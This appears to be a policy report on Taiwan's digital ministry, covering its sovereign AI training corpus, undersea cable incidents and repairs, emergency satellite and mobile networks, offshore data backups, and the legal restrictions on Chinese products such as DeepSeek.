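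Copyright slowed the work further. Taiwan's Intellectual Property Office had advised in June 2023 that copying protected works to train a model requires the owner's consent unless a court finds the use fair. Some agencies couldn't consent even to the use of text on their own websites, because contractors had written it and sold them only the right to display it. The publicly funded Central News Agency asked TAIDE for payment, while the private news site ETtoday offered its articles for free.

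### Building the corpus

MODA opened the Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus on 24 December 2025. According to MODA's *Taiwan Sovereign AI Training Corpus Goes Online*, more than 200 agencies took part, and the collection also includes text from the older open data programme. The education ministry supplied dictionaries of Mandarin, Taiwanese and Hakka, and the culture ministry supplied material on public art and cultural heritage.

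The ministry and the Intellectual Property Office wrote a standard licence for the corpus, so developers don't have to negotiate with each owner, and owners know in advance how developers may use their text. MODA's *Taiwan AI Training Corpus* describes the aim as a balance between releasing more data and protecting the original copyright holders. Agencies still have to check who owns each document, because they can't license rights they don't hold.

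Developers apply for access through a website. By the end of August 2026, 59 people and organisations had applied, including the computer maker ASUS and the IT services company Syscom, according to 三立新聞網's *資服等業者申請使用主權AI訓練語料庫* (2026). That is a modest number for eight months, although one large developer could matter more than dozens of small ones. Requiring applications lets MODA see who wants the text, but it may also deter the foreign companies whose models most people in Taiwan use.

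| Date | Tokens | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 600 million | more than 2,000 |
| April 2026 | more than 1.1 billion | – |
| July 2026 | 1.46 billion | – |
| End of August 2026 | more than 2 billion | about 5,000 |
| December 2026 | 6.5 billion | more than 8,000 |

The corpus grew nearly elevenfold in its first year, with much of the growth in the last three months. The Ministry of Environment supplied about 3.5 billion tokens, or 54 per cent of the total, including research on water quality, climate and environmental protection, according to 報新聞's *台灣主權AI語料庫近一年成長逾10倍 規模達65億Tokens* (2026). Without the ministry's data, the corpus would hold about 3 billion tokens, five times its opening size.

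Environmental research might greatly benefit a model for engineers or planners, but it teaches a model little about how people in Taiwan talk, joke or argue. For everyday language, the smaller contributions are probably more useful per token: programme transcripts from the public broadcaster's Taiwanese-language channel, literary magazines from the e-book platform Readmoo, and about 20 million tokens of Hakka material. The Hakka texts, which MODA said include poetry, teaching materials and transcripts of speech, would make up only 0.3 per cent of the December total.

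MODA has nonetheless addressed much of the Control Yuan's complaint. Hundreds of agencies now supply text under one licence, whereas a project team once had to telephone each agency. The ministry has little power to compel agencies to contribute. Lin, as deputy minister, admitted to the investigators in December 2024 that a planned law on data use had no penalties. In December 2026 MODA was giving awards to the agencies that had contributed most.

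### What the text can change in a model

A model acquires most of its language and knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. Pretraining a model from scratch on MODA's whole corpus of 6.5 billion tokens would produce a poor model. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that Project TAME, a Taiwanese model released in July 2024 by a group of companies and National Taiwan University, used nearly 500 billion tokens. MODA's corpus is about 1.3 per cent of that size.

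Developers can also take a finished open model and continue its pretraining on local text. A recent version of TAIDE, built on Google's Gemma 3, used 22 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese this way. In July, iamhlb judged that government text alone could hardly support such an effort. The corpus then held 1.46 billion tokens, less than 7 per cent of TAIDE's amount, and now holds about 30 per cent. It is now large enough to contribute substantially, though a developer would still need other sources and would probably limit the share of water-quality reports.

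Fine-tuning, which adjusts a model with a set of examples, needs far less text. A developer could turn the corpus into questions and model answers about labour law or temple festivals. The education ministry's dictionaries could help with errors with words like 土豆 at very little cost. Fine-tuning can also change how a model handles questions of value. iamhlb cites a 2026 study of Singapore in which fine-tuning made a model better at predicting the preferences of groups it had not seen, by an average of 17.4 percentage points. The gains were uneven, and for some groups the gap widened.

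Removing what a model learned earlier is harder. Tang tried to change how DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open Chinese model running offline on a laptop, answered questions about Taiwan. The model had memorised the claim that Taiwan is an inseparable part of China. Tang got it to treat Taiwan like other disputed places, such as Crimea and Kashmir, by altering its internal signals. Pushing it directly towards the opposite position did not work. The memorised claim was still in the weights and might return if a question were worded differently.

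There is little evidence so far from users of the corpus. At MODA's event on 4 December 2026, the developer community Twinkle AI described training small models to understand Taiwanese usage and culture. The company 應援科技 had built a customer service system for finance, and APMIC had trained Traditional Chinese models for legal, security and financial work. These examples show that developers can use the text, but not how much it helped, because nobody reported scores for the same model with and without the corpus. The AIEC could easily run that comparison, and the results would show MODA which kinds of text to collect next.

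Older results suggest local training can help a great deal. In 2024, TAME scored higher on Taiwan's bar exam than OpenAI's GPT-4o and 89 per cent of human candidates. The science council told the Control Yuan that TAIDE's 8-billion-parameter model came close to a Meta model almost nine times its size on five tasks, including translation and summarising. Both claims come from the models' sponsors, and the foreign models have improved greatly since.

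### How much Taiwan needs to build

Tai Hao-chun (戴豪君), an associate professor at Shih Hsin University, argues that sovereign AI does not require one country to build everything from chips and cloud services to models. Tai considers the global industry too specialised for that and thinks Taiwan should first identify its strengths and weaknesses, according to Newtalk's *AI 主權非「全都自己來」 臺灣以關鍵自主打造韌性生態鏈* (2026). The firms at MODA's press conference similarly saw no need to compete with the largest foreign models at every general skill when they could sell products based on local knowledge.

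Hou Yi-hsiu argued the opposite to the Control Yuan in 2024, before becoming MODA's deputy minister. Hou compared adapting a foreign pretrained model to teaching a foreign student who never loses the accent. Tang's experiment with DeepSeek supports this view. But a foreign accent may be acceptable in a tool that drafts contracts well, because getting the contract right matters more than sounding local.

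Singapore has tried the middle course with its public SEA-LION project, which adapts open models to Southeast Asian languages and has changed the underlying model several times. One recent version started from a Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen, and raised its score on a regional benchmark from 67.25 to 72.69. Google's Gemma 4 scored 75.16 on the same benchmark without any of Singapore's training. The difference between the two original models was larger than the gain from that training.

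This is a reason for Taiwan to spend on text and tests that developers can reuse with each new generation of models. iamhlb proposes an open competition in which teams adapt several base models using the same Taiwanese data and computing budget, and the public keeps the results. That would be a better use of money than a single attempt to match the leading laboratories. It would also give Taiwan backup models if the events of June 2026 were repeated, since a foreign government can cut off an online service far more easily than a model already stored in Taiwan.

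Lin hopes to sell some of this abroad. Lin told a business conference in July that countries looking for partners other than the United States and China could buy computing systems, cybersecurity and AI evaluation from Taiwan. CNA's *林宜敬：AIEC以台灣觀點評測模型 主權AI可創造商機* (2026) also lists software for managing computing power. A foreign customer would have little use for test questions about Yushan, but might pay for help writing its own questions.

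Any of these plans needs a stable team to retrain and retest models as better ones appear. TAIDE recruited six full-time engineers in its first phase and had two in its second. The Control Yuan found this cut hard to justify while other governments were investing heavily in sovereign AI, and asked the cabinet to reconsider whether TAIDE should remain a temporary project.

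## Keeping networks and data working under pressure from China

In February 2023, the two main cables failed between Taiwan's main island and Matsu, a group of small Taiwan-governed islands just off the Chinese coast. *Submarine cable cuts around Taiwan* (Tong, 2026) describes residents who struggled to book medical appointments and businesses that lost online orders and hotel reservations. Some people bought Chinese SIM cards to get a usable connection near the shore.

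The islands' backup, a microwave link that sends data by radio between towers, kept working but carried far less than homes and businesses needed. The disruption lasted for weeks, according to Global Taiwan Institute's *Taiwan’s Digital Vulnerabilities* (2025). MODA was five months old at the time, and much of its work since has aimed to keep essential services running if a similar disruption happens on a larger scale.

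### Sabotage, suspicion and accident

Taiwanese authorities linked the Matsu failures to Chinese vessels, but no public evidence shows that Beijing ordered them. Most later incidents are just as hard to classify.

| Date | Incident | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Both main Matsu cables fail | Taiwan suspects Chinese vessels; no proof of intent |
| January 2025 | *Shunxin 39* near a Pacific cable north of Taipei | Alleged damage |
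| February 2025 | *Hong Tai 58* breaks a cable to the Penghu islands | Proven sabotage; three-year sentence for the captain |
| March 2026 | *Hai Hong Gong 66*, a Chinese barge, damages a cable off Dongyin, in Matsu | No prosecution, for lack of evidence |
| August 2026 | A Chinese research ship lingers above a cable to the Philippines and the United States | Suspicion only |
| November 2026 (reported) | Four Chinese survey ships repeatedly slow and stop above cables | Suspicion only |

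The Togo-flagged ship *Hong Tai 58* had a Chinese crew. *Cutting the Line* (Collins, 2026) recounts that the ship slowed near the cable route, did not answer repeated radio calls from the coast guard and dropped anchor. Shortly afterwards, engineers at Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest telecoms company, detected a break in the cable. The court established what the captain intended, but not whether anyone gave an order.

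Beijing has called such incidents routine maritime accidents and accused Taiwan of politicising them, according to GeoSecurity Forum's *Taiwan Strait Cable Cuts* (2025). In December 2025, Chinese investigators concluded that Taiwanese smugglers had controlled *Hong Tai 58*, according to a Reuters report that Collins cites.

Accidents cause most cable damage. The Cipher Brief, an American security news site, cites a UN estimate of 150 to 200 incidents a year worldwide, most of them caused by dredging, dragged anchors or natural disasters. But most of the ships that caused damage around Taiwan and in the Baltic Sea had Chinese or Russian owners or registration, according to *Toward Undersea Cable Resilience* (2026). That pattern may point to sabotage, though Chinese ships are common around Taiwan and would cause many of the accidents there too.

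Prosecutors may have little evidence to use even when nobody disputes that a ship damaged a cable. In July, they dropped the case against the captain of a barge that damaged the Dongyin cable, as described in Focus Taiwan's *Chinese barge captain not prosecuted over Dongyin subsea cable damage* (2026). There is even less evidence against the research ship in TechRadar's *Chinese vessel returns to spotlight after appearing above Taiwan internet cable* and the survey ships described by 이 (2026) in *“설마 끊으려고?” 중국 조사선 4척, 대만 해저케이블 주변서 ‘비정상적 움직임’*. Those crews may have been mapping targets for a future conflict, but their odd courses don't prove it.

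### New cables, slow repairs and tougher penalties

When a cable breaks, operators move its traffic to other cables, so MODA has encouraged them to build more. Two international cables, SJC2 and Apricot, entered service in 2025. In its April 2026 report, MODA scheduled three domestic cables for completion that June: one to Matsu, one to Penghu and one between Penghu and Kinmen. Premier Cho launched the Matsu cable on 18 September, according to Focus Taiwan's *New Taiwan-Matsu cable boosts communications resilience* (2026).

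In 2025 MODA approved four grants to strengthen the stations where international cables come ashore. Since 2026 its grants have also covered better warning systems and faster repairs.

Extra cables protect well against a single break but less well against several at once. Jason Hsu, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, describes a model in which an attacker cuts three clusters of cables near the Bashi Channel, south of Taiwan. Taiwan would lose nearly all its bandwidth almost instantly, which would cost about US$55 million a day, not counting disruption to the chip supply chain.

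Taiwan owns no dedicated repair ship, and the world's repair fleet takes more than 40 days on average to fix a break. At Hsu's rate, 40 days would cost US$2.2 billion, so saving even a few days would pay for a good deal of repair capacity. 9DASHLINE's *Taiwan’s undersea cables are an Indo-Pacific crisis test* points out that fast repair also makes cable cutting less useful as a tool of pressure.

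The government has also raised the legal risk for shipowners. Since 5 January 2026, Article 72 of the Telecommunications Management Act has let the authorities confiscate ships and equipment used to damage a cable on purpose. The change came with amendments to six other laws, which an opinion article in The Jerusalem Post welcomed as a deterrent. Losing a ship should worry an owner more than a hired captain's prison sentence. But prosecutors still have to prove intent, and the Dongyin barge damaged a cable twelve weeks after the amendment took effect.

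### Microwave links and mobile networks

If all the cables to an outlying island fail, its traffic moves to microwave links. MODA subsidises operators to build these links or add capacity, which is the most direct response to what went wrong in Matsu. Microwave towers generally need a clear line of sight to each other, so they can connect nearby islands but cannot replace cables across the Pacific.

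Mobile phones also need towers that have power and a working connection to the network. By March 2026, operators had used MODA's subsidies to build 16 disaster-resistant towers in the Yunlin, Chiayi and Tainan area, up from two at the end of 2025. The subsidies also paid for generators and for vehicles that carry a base station with a satellite link. Taiwan has more than 48,000 5G base stations, so the 16 towers can protect service in only a few places.

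A cell tower is useless without its operator's core network, the central system that identifies subscribers and routes their calls. Each operator normally has its own core. According to its 2025 programme results, MODA connected 30 base-station vehicles from three operators to a shared backup core in a Taiwanese cloud that year. If an operator's core went down, crews could drive a vehicle to the affected area and give officials and rescue workers basic service.

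MODA also studied a backup core in another country, in case all the cores in Taiwan failed. These technical trials showed that the vehicles can connect to the backup, but not how many people they could serve in an emergency. A separate plan to carry a mobile relay on a high-flying drone stalled for most of 2025 because of budget cuts and restarted that October.

### What satellites can carry

Satellites can work when both the cables and the local network are down. MODA's emergency network has 196 sites, of which 130 connect government offices or other key locations by satellite and 66 connect mobile base stations. The network cost about NT$160 million in 2025, or roughly NT$816,000 per site. Since 2026, public bodies, schools and state-owned companies have also been able to order service from OneWeb, which uses low-orbit satellites, or SES, whose satellites orbit higher.

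Satellites can carry only a tiny fraction of the data that cables can. Rear Admiral Studeman, quoted in The Cipher Brief, compares terabytes by cable with gigabytes by satellite, a difference of about a thousand times.

Suppose each of the 196 sites had a link of 100 megabits per second. Together they would carry 19.6 gigabits per second, about 2 per cent of one terabit, while a single modern cable can carry many terabits per second. Each site could handle roughly 1,000 voice calls or 20 high-definition video streams at once. The whole network could handle about 196,000 calls, or fewer than 4,000 video streams, for a population of 23 million.

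At that capacity, the government could keep giving orders, coordinating rescues and sending text messages, but most offices would lose their foreign cloud services. Television would be less affected, because one satellite signal can serve any number of viewers. MODA already pays to send 23 channels by satellite, mainly to remote areas and outlying islands. According to MODA's evaluation of its 2025 programmes, technicians switched between the northern and southern ground stations 22 times that year to keep the signal running through typhoons and heavy rain.

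According to the same evaluation, the emergency network restored communications after storms before electricity returned. This is better evidence than a drill, since the failures were real. But a storm usually damages one region and the rest of the country can help, which might not be possible in a large attack. MODA held only two small drills in 2025, with Tainan's fire department, the coast guard and Chunghwa Telecom. The reviewers asked for more drills, covering different kinds of network failure.

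Foreign companies own all these satellites. OneWeb belongs to Eutelsat, a French company, and SES is based in Luxembourg. In a crisis, either company could give other customers priority, or its government could put pressure on it. MODA also depends on the services' exclusive agent in Taiwan to maintain the 196 sites.

Starlink, the largest low-orbit satellite network, does not supply MODA. Earlier talks with its owner, SpaceX, broke down over Taiwan's limits on foreign ownership of telecoms operators. MODA is instead studying newer networks such as Amazon Leo, planning sites and testing whether the service is reliable enough. In June 2026, Lin told two visiting members of the US Congress that Taiwan hoped to work with foreign low-orbit operators, 蕃新聞 reported. Another supplier would make Taiwan less dependent on any one company, but Amazon is subject to US orders, like the one that made Anthropic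 switch off two models that same month.

### Copies of government data abroad

Working networks are of little use if the government loses its records, so seven ministries copy key public-service systems to commercial clouds abroad every year and practise restoring them. They had completed 14 of these exercises by the end of 2025.

The exercises showed that ministries could send their data abroad and load it back onto servers in Taiwan. MODA recorded that the targets were met, but did not say how long the restoration took or how much recent data was missing, which matters most to people waiting for a pension or a prescription.

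Restoring data this way also requires servers in Taiwan and a fast connection abroad, both of which an attack might destroy. At 100 megabits per second, one terabyte would take about 22 hours to return, and ten terabytes more than nine days. With the cables down, it would be quicker to run the service in the foreign cloud and send only individual answers over satellite. An exercise that tested this would be harder but more useful. MODA plans to finish guidance on core backups by the end of 2026.

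Taiwan also gives up some legal control when it stores copies abroad. Pension databases and AI models are subject to the law of the country where their servers are. A foreign court could order a cloud company to hand over Taiwanese records, or a foreign government could block access to them.

In 2025, MODA wrote a technical document on restricting where the main cloud platforms store data, and inspected how nine agencies used clouds abroad, according to its performance report. Choosing where data is stored gives only partial control over it, because US law can require an American company to produce data it stores outside the United States.

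Encryption protects data better if only Taiwan holds the keys, but keys kept only in Taiwan could be lost along with the original records. Estonia has another solution, a treaty that gives its backup data centre in Luxembourg embassy-like protections. Taiwan would find such a treaty harder to get because few countries formally recognise it.

The exchange still seems worthwhile for records that prove who people are or what they own, because a foreign court order is a smaller danger than losing the only copy. It seems less worthwhile for intelligence files, which could do more harm if they leaked than if they disappeared.

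### Defending government systems

Cyberattacks can also shut down a service without damaging cables. The Administration for Cyber Security prepares public bodies for such attacks with audits, shared warnings and practice attacks. It planned exercises with 72 agencies in 2026.

MODA is introducing "zero trust" in the most sensitive agencies, which means checking users and devices even when they are inside the office network. By the end of 2025, 39 of these agencies had identity checks, and 30 of those also had device checks. MODA planned to add device checks at seven more in 2026. Forty-four agencies in this class use MODA's data exchange system, so at least five still lacked identity checks.

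With both checks in place, a thief needs more than a stolen password to get in. The checks do less to stop staff who already have legitimate access, which was the problem alleged at NICS in June 2026.

In 2025, the government's backbone network, which connects more than 3,250 public bodies, blocked an average of over 580 million attacks a month, or about 19 million a day. But coverage of Lin's interview with an Austrian newspaper in November 2026 put the number for Taiwan at 2.8 million a day. The two figures probably measure different things. Security software may log every automated probe as an attack, so one person with a scanning tool can produce thousands.

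Neither total measures how many attackers got in. Two smaller figures from 2025 are more informative. MODA reported 57 attempts to overwhelm the backbone with traffic, and it handled 23 security incidents at telecoms and broadcasting companies.

Taiwan can share its long experience of such attacks with other governments. In June, Lin told the visiting members of Congress that Taiwan had gathered valuable data from real attacks and wanted to work with like-minded partners. Lin also discussed cybersecurity on the September visit to Washington and met US officials, think tanks and technology companies, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan digital minister discusses AI, cybersecurity during U.S. visit* (2026).

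The two countries already work together on the security of defence suppliers. In September 2025 they completed a joint assessment under CMMC, the US cybersecurity standard for defence contractors. MODA also helped seven Taiwanese companies adopt the standard that year.

### DeepSeek and other Chinese products

On 31 January 2025, MODA told public bodies not to use DeepSeek, the Chinese AI service that had just become popular around the world. The ministry warned that the service could send government information abroad. It relied on 2019 cabinet rules restricting products considered a danger to national cybersecurity.

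The restriction has had a firmer legal basis since 1 December 2025, when the amended Cyber Security Management Act took effect. Article 11 bars public bodies from downloading, installing or using such products, including information and communications products from mainland Chinese, Hong Kong or Macau brands. It also covers devices that agencies issue to staff for work and, where security requires it, public screens and internet access at places that agencies run themselves or through contractors. Article 27 lets ministries restrict some organisations outside government, including operators of critical infrastructure.

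The law therefore covers Alibaba's Qwen and Chinese routers and cameras as well as DeepSeek. It does not ban ordinary citizens or most private companies from using them.

Open models are harder to judge. DeepSeek's online service sends users' questions to the company, but a downloaded copy can run offline and send nothing. That removes the main reason for the 2025 restriction, although the copy may still contain hidden flaws or repeat Beijing's political claims. Article 11 appears to cover the offline copy anyway because of its brand. It is less clear whether it covers a product that a Taiwanese company built on Qwen and sells under its own name.

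MODA has a review procedure that could settle such cases. Agencies submit information about a suspect product, and MODA consults the other bodies concerned, then shares the result across government.
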